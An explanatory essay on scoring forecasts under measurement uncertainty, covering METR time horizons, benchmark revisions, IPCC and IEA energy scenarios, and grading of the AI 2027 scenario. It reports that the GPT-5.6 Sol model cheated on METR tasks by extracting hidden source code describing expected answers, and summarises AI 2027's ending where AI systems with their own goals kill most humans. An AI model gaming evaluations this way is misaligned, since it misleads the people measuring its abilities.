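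The curve is easiest to place when a model solves the short tasks and fails the long ones. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper limit was 4.7 times the lower. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was 13 times the lower. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

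### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

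Suppose a forecaster had published an 80% range of 8 to 16 hours for this model, and a more cautious forecaster had published 5 to 80 hours. The table gives their interval scores in doublings, since horizons grow by multiplication. The first range is one doubling wide, and an outcome of 71 hours is 2.15 doublings above its upper limit, so its score is 1 + 10 × 2.15 = 22.5.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon (95% interval) | Score for 8–16 hours | Score for 5–80 hours |
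|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 1.0 (hit) | 4.0 (hit) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13–11,400) | 22.5 (miss) | 4.0 (hit) |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | over 41.8 (miss) | over 21.5 (miss) |

The narrow forecast wins under METR's usual rule and loses under the other two. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't settle this, because the rules define "completing a task" differently.

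### Scoring the forecast fairly

The best remedy is to set the rule before anyone knows the result. A forecast question should specify the task suite and its version, how to treat cheating, the date the judge will read the value, and what happens if METR publishes no value or disowns it. If the forecaster wrote only "METR's 50% time horizon", the judge has a good reason to use 11.3 hours, because METR had its rule on cheating before it tested this model. The judge should still mention that METR doesn't trust the figure.

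A forecasting question tied to METR's public chart might have had no outcome. METR adds a model once it has an estimate it considers reliable, and in early September 2026 the chart's update log still ended on 8 May, before the Sol evaluation. If METR leaves out models that are too capable or too prone to cheating to measure, a forecaster's record on the chart will lack the outcomes most likely to exceed her ranges, and her coverage will look better than it should.

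If nobody fixed the rule, the judge can report the score under each one, as in the table. Some verdicts are the same under every rule. For example, a range of 1 to 4 hours for Sol would have missed under all three, and it lies below the 95% intervals that METR gives for two of them.

A judge can also limit scoring to what the measurement can settle. If METR can establish only that a model's horizon is above 16 hours, the judge can score the probability that the forecast implied for that outcome. Assuming equal tails, the forecaster with the range of 8 to 16 hours gave it 10%, so her Brier score would be 0.81. Someone who gave it 50% would score 0.25.

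The third approach is to add measurement error to the forecast distribution. This makes sense if the forecaster was predicting the model's true horizon and METR's figure is a noisy reading of it. With independent errors on a log scale, the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sigma_{\text{forecast}}^2+\sigma_{\text{measurement}}^2.$$

An 80% range of 8 to 16 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.27 in the natural logarithm, if the distribution is a bell curve on that scale. METR's 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours corresponds to about 0.53, ignoring its slight lopsidedness. Combining the two as independent errors gives 0.60, so the 80% range for METR's published figure widens to about 5.3 to 24 hours. This range still includes 11.3 hours and excludes 71 and 270 hours.

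Without this step, a good forecaster can look overconfident. If her 80% ranges for the true horizon were perfectly calibrated and as narrow as 8 to 16 hours, and METR's errors were always this large, METR's published values would fall inside them only about 44% of the time.

But if she was predicting the figure METR would publish, she should have allowed for noise herself, and widening her range afterwards would give her credit for caution she didn't show. The wording of the question normally determines which she was doing. Either way, the judge should treat rival forecasts and the baseline the same way.

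Checking whether the forecast range and METR's interval overlap isn't enough. A forecast of 39 to 60 hours overlaps METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours, but only between 39 and 40 hours, and METR's best estimate is far below the forecast range.

### Levels and growth rates

METR's intervals also leave out part of the uncertainty, because METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, adds the uncertainty in those times, which widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If all the human times were too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours would become 4.9 or 26 hours, both outside the range of 8 to 16. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages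 exclude, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. So a forecast that horizons will double every five months is easier to grade than a forecast that they will reach 12 hours by a certain date. However, ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which public data can't rule out.

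Growth rates still depend on the period the judge chooses. METR's first headline estimate was a doubling every seven months. After METR released an updated suite, Time Horizon 1.1, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace among recent models at a doubling about every 3.5 months. A forecast of a doubling every four months could look too fast against the long trend and slightly too slow against the recent one.

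The choice of tasks can matter more than any of these corrections. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on that work would be below four hours, so the forecast of 8 to 16 hours would be too high, even for agents several months newer than Sol. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. This difference is a strong objection to using METR's figure as a measure of ordinary office work, but it doesn't refute a forecast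 about METR's suite.

METR's newest results are also uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. "About a working week" is second-hand and rounded, so it is too vague to judge a forecast range such as 30 to 38 hours, though it would be enough to reject a forecast of two hours.

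The time horizon at 80% success is shorter and so easier to measure with the existing tasks. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. That already exceeds the 3.4 hours that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected by the end of the year. If the panel's question counts this model, the median forecast was too low before most of the forecast period had passed.

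### Benchmarks that change after the forecast

Several outcomes in the 2025 AI Digest survey were less settled than a single percentage suggests. For example, Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60% from 6.3 to 12.6 points. With this revision, an 80% range of 45% to 70% changes from a hit to a miss, and its interval score worsens from 25 to 51. The revision can also turn a miss into a hit if the range begins between the two figures.

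OSWorld also changed during the year. An update in July altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. People who made forecasts in January were therefore predicting scores on a test that had changed by December. A judge could check how much the update affected scores by running one older model on both versions, if somebody kept the original.

The survey's starting value and outcome for FrontierMath came from different organisations. The 24% that respondents saw was based on OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was only about 18.7%, so the best score rose by 22 points by its measurements, compared with about 17 points from the stated starting value. Respondents who answered after the o3 announcement had a median forecast of roughly 45%, 21 points above the value they saw, so they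 overestimated the final score but may have predicted the improvement almost exactly.

Epoch AI later found errors in the benchmark too, and its corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed faults in 42% of the problems. If the set used in 2025 had the same share of faulty problems and no model got credit for any of them, a score of 40.7% would mean about 70% on the sound ones. That is an extreme case, but it matters for forecasts between 50% and 75%, which count as large overestimates when compared with the original score. Epoch AI's own reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and blamed his miss partly on misjudging which problems AI could solve, but faulty problems may also have contributed.

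On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, the median forecast was 88%, but the best model scored 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the gap, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Credit for about 36 more problems would have raised the best model's score to 88%, so the median forecast might have been almost exactly right if the tests had been better. However, OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have made the reported score too high.

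RE-Bench, the machine learning test, has a smaller gap. Its result of 1.13 came from five of the seven tasks. For the average over all seven to reach the median forecast of 1.1, the two missing tasks would have needed to average about 1.03. If they had averaged 0.6, about the level at the start of the survey, the overall result would have been 0.98, and forecast ranges with a lower end of 1.0 would have changed from hits to misses.

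A faulty test or a late revision does not automatically cancel a forecast's original grade. If the question asked for the reported score at the end of 2025, the forecaster should have allowed for both possibilities. Corrections to the score matter more when someone uses the miss to argue that AI itself improved faster or more slowly than forecasters expected.

### Excused misses and invented ones

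A forecaster's defenders can use an uncertain outcome to excuse almost any miss. With the cheating attempts discarded, METR's estimate for Sol is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If a judge treats this interval as a symmetric error on the log scale and adds it to the forecast of 8 to 16 hours, the forecast range becomes about 1.2 to 107 hours, and 71 hours counts as a hit. But almost all of that added width comes from the fact that METR couldn't set an upper limit, which is no reason to think the true value was far below 71 hours. If the judge uses only the lower side of METR's interval, the widened range ends at about 36 hours and the forecast still misses.

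Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating one figure as exact. Someone who quotes only the 270 hours can say that the model reached 17 times the forecaster's upper limit, but that figure gives the model credit for stolen answers. Even under METR's usual rule, a small miss may mean little. If the forecaster had published a range of 12 to 20 hours, the estimate of 11.3 hours would have fallen just below it. But that estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, so METR's data could hardly distinguish the miss from a hit.

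## Climate and energy scenarios without probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 possible paths for the world's greenhouse gas emissions to 2100 and gave none of them a probability. The paths therefore provide no median to compare with the outcome and no stated chance that the outcome would fall outside their range. Many energy scenarios also lack probabilities, and their users often make up for this by treating one scenario as the forecast.

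The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* starts from four storylines about population, the economy and technology. A1 is a world of very fast economic growth, and one variant, A1FI, relies heavily on fossil fuels. A2 is a divided world with high population growth and slower technical change. In B1, countries look for global solutions and move towards services and clean technology, while in B2 they prefer local solutions. Six modelling groups turned these storylines into numerical emissions paths.

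The IPCC team agreed there could be no "best guess", because the future was inherently unpredictable and people would disagree about which storyline was likelier. They chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one for readers to mistake for the most likely. They also warned readers not to infer probabilities from how many paths ended at each level of emissions. If 15 paths end near one level and three near another, the difference reflects what the six groups chose to model.

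According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the lead authors unanimously believed that no method of giving probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass review. Any probabilities would also have been conditional, because the IPCC's terms of reference excluded new climate policies from the scenarios and the authors left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios.

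### The exchange of 2001

The IPCC's 2001 warming range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C came from climate models run on these scenarios and had no stated likelihood. The upper value attracted attention because it had previously been 3.5 °C. Stephen Schneider, whose 1971 temperature projection failed both later tests, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that combating global warming required first assessing its likelihood. He expected users without guidance to pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely.

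Within months, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight, because they needed probabilities for emissions to calculate a range for warming. Their 90% range was 1.7 to 4.9 °C. The IPCC came close to inviting equal weighting when it called its scenarios "equally valid". Another team used different methods and put the 90% range at 1.1 to 4.5 °C.

Schneider (2006) argues in *Climate Change: Do We Know Enough for Policy Action?* that experts should give odds for emissions even when they have low confidence in those odds. Risk is probability times consequences, so a government choosing between climate policy, housing and clean water needs to know both. A 10-kilometre asteroid impact would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but preventing one isn't a priority because the odds are about one in 100 million per year. If experts won't give odds for emissions,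 politicians will have to guess what the experts think.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. The best argument for their side is that emissions in 2080 depend on choices people haven't made yet, whereas a physical quantity such as climate sensitivity already has a value that measurements can narrow down. Some of those choices will be reactions to the projections themselves. If experts announce a 90% chance of very high emissions, governments may adopt policies that prevent them, and someone judging the forecast later couldn't tell whether the 90% was wrong.

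Nakicenovic and three co-authors took the argument further in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They describe climate policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. They warn that experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and that decision-makers will believe whichever ones suit their politics. They suggest starting with a policy, testing it in many possible futures and finding those in which it fails. Analysts can then work out how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. Smith and Stern (2011) likewise argue that governments can act rationally on climate risks without probabilities.

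This is good advice for someone choosing a policy, and it requires much less from the experts, who only have to say whether a probability is above or below some threshold. However, someone judging the work later can check whether the analysts overlooked the kind of future that occurred, but not whether they were overconfident.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Schneider acknowledged that any single 100-year path has practically no chance of coming true exactly. Dessai and Hulme, whom the IPCC cites, argued in 2004 that people can still judge one scenario more likely than another if each represents a cluster of similar futures. For example, forecasters can estimate the probability that emissions in 2100 will be above today's level, even if they can't give one for the exact path in the A1FI scenario.

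However, such judgments can be badly wrong, as Schneider's own informal evidence shows. He regularly asked audiences whether the egalitarian B1 world was more probable than the fossil-fuelled A1FI world, and no more than half a dozen people out of thousands thought so. In 2007, the IPCC's best estimates of warming by the 2090s were about 2.3 °C above pre-industrial levels for B1 and 4.5 °C for A1FI. More recent estimates of around 3 °C by 2100 are closer to B1. The audiences may have been right about greed and equality, but these were poor guides to emissions, which a careful elicitation would have asked about directly.

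### How a detailed story narrows the future

In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that past projections of energy use and emissions had been systematically overconfident and that detailed scenario storylines would make this worse. People find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each extra detail makes it less probable. If a story has five independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 17%.

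A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result. Someone who has read about a fast-growing world that runs on fossil fuels may associate high emissions with rapid growth, and overlook a poor, crowded world that burns a lot of coal. Readers given four storylines can therefore end up with a narrower view of the future than readers asked how high or low emissions could go.

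Defenders of storylines reasonably answer that a story keeps the numbers consistent. The IPCC told users not to combine the population of one scenario with the economy of another, because birth rates, incomes and energy use affect each other. A statistical model can include such links too, but only if its builders think of them. Storylines seem more useful for finding possibilities than for judging how likely they are.

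Scenario sets can also be too narrow. Innovations Report's *Overconfidence leads to bias in climate change estimations* describes a study in which past emissions scenarios missed as much as 40% of a probabilistic projection. The study compares one set of projections with another, so it doesn't prove that the scenarios were too narrow to cover what will happen. But it is a reason to doubt that 40 paths necessarily cover nearly every outcome.

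### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Around 2010, researchers gave climate modellers a new set of four standard inputs, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the approximate forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, combined a large population with slow technical progress and heavy coal use, and was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as a high-emissions extreme that, with a low one, brackets more plausible paths. An extreme is useful in climate modelling because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variability.

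Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The label is understandable, since the pathway assumes no climate policy, but it presents the highest-emission scenario in its set as the expected one. A study of crop losses under RCP8.5 can be sound as an estimate of what those emissions would cause. Describing the losses as what will happen unless governments act turns that estimate into a doubtful forecast.

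Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this use in *Nature* in January 2020. They called RCP8.5 a highly unlikely worst case that would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and considered paths leading to about 3 °C of warming more plausible. They also recommended assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios, which reopened the dispute of 2001. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) opposed a single set of best-estimate probabilities because they feared it would give decision-makers a false sense of certainty.

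Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain estimates of emissions from land use.

Even without that objection, a match up to 2020 only weakly supports calling the pathway business as usual in 2100. The four RCPs hadn't separated much by 2020, so a good fit to the early years is compatible with very different emissions later in the century. The comparison up to mid-century is more relevant, but it relied on projections by the International Energy Agency, which has long underestimated solar power. The defence is strongest for studies that look only a few decades ahead, where total emissions matter more than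 the shape of the path.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues presented the newest scenario set for climate models in 2026. They consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. The set's high scenario is lower than RCP8.5. Sarofim (2026), in *Certainties and Uncertainties*, notes that warming in this scenario should still pass 4 °C by 2150, and that van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to run every scenario at least to that year. Researchers will therefore still have the simulations of a very hot world they need to estimate damage at high temperatures.

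Dropping the scenario shows that an extreme possibility has become less likely. President Trump took the change as an admission that the projections had been wrong, but the scenario's developers had not published it as their forecast. His criticism does apply to the many people who had presented the scenario as the expected outcome.

### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its main scenario follows the policies that governments have adopted or announced. The table compares solar capacity in three editions with actual capacity, in gigawatts (GW).

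| Edition | Main scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 180 GW in total by January 2015 |
| 2017 | About 74 GW added per year, on average, to 2040 | Over 90 GW added in 2017; 450 to 600 GW in 2024 |
| 2023 | 500 GW added in 2030 | 450 to 600 GW added in 2024 |

Counts for 2024 vary partly because some measure the output of the panels and others measure the smaller output that reaches the grid. The higher count already exceeds the 2023 edition's figure for 2030, while the lower count falls within 10% of it. By either measure, total capacity at the end of 2024 was at least ten times the 2010 edition's projection.

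The IEA responds that its scenarios show where stated policies lead and aren't forecasts. This explains more of the misses than its critics tend to admit. Governments have mostly increased their support for solar power over time, so a scenario that leaves out future policies should be too low nearly every year. A long run of underestimates would then not be evidence of a faulty model. The editions also aren't independent, because a boom in Chinese installations makes all the earlier ones look too low at once.

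But this answer is weaker for the first few years of each projection, when policy has had little time to change. The 2010 edition implied additions of roughly 10 GW a year, although the world added about 17 GW in 2010. Some decline was conceivable, because several European countries were cutting subsidies. Yet a projection that repeated the 2010 additions every year would have reached 180 GW in early 2019, about four years late, while the IEA's was more than nine years late.

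Part of the error also came from overestimated solar costs, which policy doesn't fully explain. The 2020 edition had 43% more solar output in 2040 than the 2018 edition. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported that this was partly because a new analysis had found solar power to be 20% to 50% cheaper than the agency had thought. Policy affects costs, for instance by making loans cheaper, but an overestimate of current costs is a mistake in the model's inputs. Experts and trend models also forecast solar costs that were too high.

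The IEA also publishes a series of market reports that it does call forecasts. In 2022, it raised its five-year forecast for growth in renewable power by 30%, its largest upward revision until then. This was again partly due to policy, as the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had prompted new measures. In 2025, the agency lowered its forecast by 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China. These revisions support the IEA's view that policy matters a great deal. But forecasters are supposed to anticipate policy changes, so such changes don't excuse errors in these reports.

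A proper conditional evaluation would add the policies governments later adopted to the 2010 model and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still projected too little solar power, the remaining error would come from its cost assumptions or its limits on growth. Outsiders can't easily run this test without the agency's model. Judging from the published figures, the omission of future policies probably explains the direction of the long-range errors, while high cost assumptions and pessimism about growth probably made them much larger.

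### What a judge can test

A judge can check whether the outcome fell inside a scenario set, but a hit means little if the set is wide. Warming at any steady rate between 0.13 and 0.53 °C per decade from 1990 to 2100 would fall within the range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C. The lower rate is below the trend observed since 1970 and the upper rate is more than twice that trend, so someone who knew nothing about economics or energy could have drawn a range that did as well.

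The two 90% ranges from 2001 are easier to compare because they come with a probability. At 3 °C of warming, Wigley and Raper's range would have the better interval score, 3.2 against 3.4 for the other range. At 1.5 °C, its score would worsen to 7.2, while the other would stay at 3.4. Wigley and Raper's range assumes no climate policy, so a low outcome would need careful interpretation.

Scenarios start from the same present and take decades to diverge, and the IPCC says its tools are less suitable for periods of a decade or less. Actual outcomes are therefore almost certain to stay inside the set of scenarios for the first ten years. Leaving it that early would be much more informative, because it would suggest that the modellers had misjudged the starting point or how fast things can change. It also helps to report where in the set the outcomes fall. If emissions follow the bottom edge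 for 20 years, the set may be off-centre even though they never leave it.

A scenario's internal logic can be tested when its conditions come true. If incomes and population grow as A1 assumes but energy use doesn't grow as projected, the model's link between them was wrong. A judge has to assess each scenario as a whole and can't credit the IPCC with both the population of A2 and the economic growth of A1FI, because no published scenario combined them.

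It also matters whether anyone treated one scenario as the expected case. The IPCC tried hard to prevent this in 2000, but Schneider reports that many people considered A1B, a version of A1 with a balanced mix of energy sources, the most likely. Those readers made their own forecast. The IEA bears more responsibility, because for several years it called its main scenario the "central scenario" of the *World Energy Outlook*, while saying that it wasn't a forecast. A reader could reasonably take "central" to mean "most likely", much as Hansen's readers could with his middle scenario. A judge can fairly compare the IEA's central scenario with a simple baseline, as long as the judge also reports the condition attached to the scenario.

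### Putting probabilities on emissions

Some researchers have tried to add probabilities to a set of scenarios while keeping its variety. The idea predates the IPCC. In *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (1983), Nordhaus and Yohe used a simple model to identify the main uncertain influences on emissions, then made a best guess and estimated the uncertainty around it.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, published a much larger set of projections in 2022. Its researchers extended the United Nations' statistical method for population and combined it with a statistical model and expert surveys on economic growth. They also asked experts to give ranges for emissions at different levels of growth, allowing for possible changes in climate policy. They then used a computer to draw 10,000 paths for population, growth and emissions. A climate modeller can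 use each path like an ordinary scenario, and the share of paths above a given level is the probability of exceeding it.

This provides the odds Schneider demanded and answers some of the objections to them. The probability covers a range of futures instead of one story, and it includes uncertainty about policy, so an unexpected policy can't excuse a miss. But the numbers are still the judgments of a small group, and Lempert and colleagues could fairly reply that precise percentages hide how little anyone knows about politics in 2100.

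Sarofim calls these projections outdated because renewable energy and storage have improved faster than the experts anticipated, although he knows of no good alternative for his purpose. He ran 398 of the paths through a simple climate model, running each one with 841 settings. By 2150, 15% of the results were above 4.4 °C, the median warming at the end of this century under RCP8.5's successor. If the paths are too high, as he suspects, the 15% is too high as well. He also warned when he posted the analysis that corrections to the code would probably change many details, but not the main conclusions.

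In his breakdown, natural variability accounts for more than half of the uncertainty about temperature for the first 14 years or so, and emissions become the largest source only after about a century. Temperature records will therefore be of very little use for judging the emissions probabilities for decades. A better test is to compare those probabilities with actual emissions, which researchers estimate every year.

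Others have tried to attach probabilities to existing scenarios. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions that each standard pathway implies with five sets of probabilistic simulations from four economic models, to obtain several estimates of the pathways' relative likelihood. If the five disagree widely, users at least learn how much the odds depend on the model. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, propose two other methods. One chooses the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond what is known. The other converts economists' estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide into probabilities for future climate policies. Because governments have persistently done less than economists recommend, the second method corrects for that gap. The correction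 is itself a forecast about politics, and it will be too pessimistic if governments start to catch up.

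## AI scenarios graded as if they were forecasts

The IPCC deliberately published its emissions scenarios without probabilities. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is harder to classify because it is a long, detailed story about the near future accompanied by forecasts with probabilities. Reviewers have since graded the story, the forecasts and sometimes a mixture of the two.

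In the story, AI systems get steadily better at programming and can do nearly all of it by early 2027. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research, and China steals its leading model. The systems then improve themselves and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humans survive.

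### What the authors expected

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* why it places this burst of self-improvement in 2027. That was the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project began, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, or mode, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

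Eli Lifland, another main author, lists both men's past median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
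| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median shifted earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then shifted later by about three and a half years over the next nine months. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and moved even further than Lifland's before 2021. A forecaster whose median shifts this much needs a wide uncertainty range.

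The most likely years are less well documented. In *50*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. In the same interview, recorded before the team's April 2026 update, he puts his own and Kokotajlo's most likely year at around 2028 or 2029.

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 also means that he gave AGI by the end of 2027 a probability below 50%, but it doesn't show how far below. The probability could have been about 40%, or it could have been 30%. Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave it 20%. If 2027 ends without AGI, a forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.04, where lower is better. A judge should therefore use a probability that Kokotajlo stated at the time rather than infer one from the title.

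### How the change grew in the news

When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predictions. The *Irish Examiner*'s "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" contrasted the 2030s with 2027 and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's result at median settings. The settings were also Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

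The size of the change depends on which two numbers a reader compares.

| Comparison | Old | New | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his mode | 2027 | about 2028–2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode with the reported date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

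The last comparison mixes two summaries, two people's judgments and possibly two milestones. But a consistent comparison also shows a delay. Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away nine months later.

The AI Futures Project accepts some responsibility, because it hadn't reported the old medians or the new modes very prominently. In a comment under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a team member says they contacted each publication and only one replied, denying that its article contained an error.

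### Grading the story's first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the leading company in the story was worth that much in June.

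The overall pace depends on how much each prediction counts. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders prefer to average within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they consider computing power less informative than what AI systems can do with it. Their argument is reasonable, but they chose this method while grading, when they could see its effect on the result.

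The choice greatly affects the dates. In the story, the takeoff, which is the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, lasts through 2027. The dates in the table come from stretching the time since publication to match each pace. Those for 65% match the authors' dates, and the rest are calculated the same way.

| Aggregate | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
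| Lowest category figure | 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

A constant pace is an assumption. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for this, they estimate that the 65% pace would lead to a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

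METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors originally showed on a graph. That curve contained an error, and against a corrected curve from the same April 2025 model the ratio is 1.04. The first ratio is the right one for judging what readers were told, and the second for judging whether the model was right. However, the authors chose the corrected curve as a central example from the simulations that reach superhuman programming in March 2027. Many curves that later separate look alike in their first year, so a good match so far is only weak evidence that the March 2027 date will hold.

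This problem will grow by the end of 2026. On a path matching the story's speed, the old model puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks by then. The authors' newer model, on a path meant to match the same speed, puts it at about a year. These targets differ by a factor of roughly 17, so the same measurement could suggest that progress is ahead of the story or far behind it, depending on which model is used. METR's difficulty in measuring long horizons adds further uncertainty.

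### When the starting point was wrong

The multiplier also works poorly when the authors misjudged the starting level. They have lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 is now similar to their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

Suppose a forecaster says that AI speeds up research by 20% now and will speed it up by 40% in a year, but later evidence shows that the true figures were 10% and 20%. Measured from her stated starting point of 20%, there was no progress, although the speed-up doubled as she predicted. A single pace figure can't show that she was wrong about the level but right about the growth rate.

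This caused a dispute on the blog Second Thoughts, which had used a figure of 17% for this prediction. A member of the AI 2027 team objected that readers might think progress had been only 17% as fast as expected. The blog's author agreed to edit the post.

The written predictions are harder to grade, and the authors judge most of them to be on pace. They predicted personal-assistant agents that would struggle to gain widespread use, which seems accurate. Their fictional leading company was three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas they estimate that the real lead among the top American companies is zero to two months. Their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it, and they admit it was an easy prediction.

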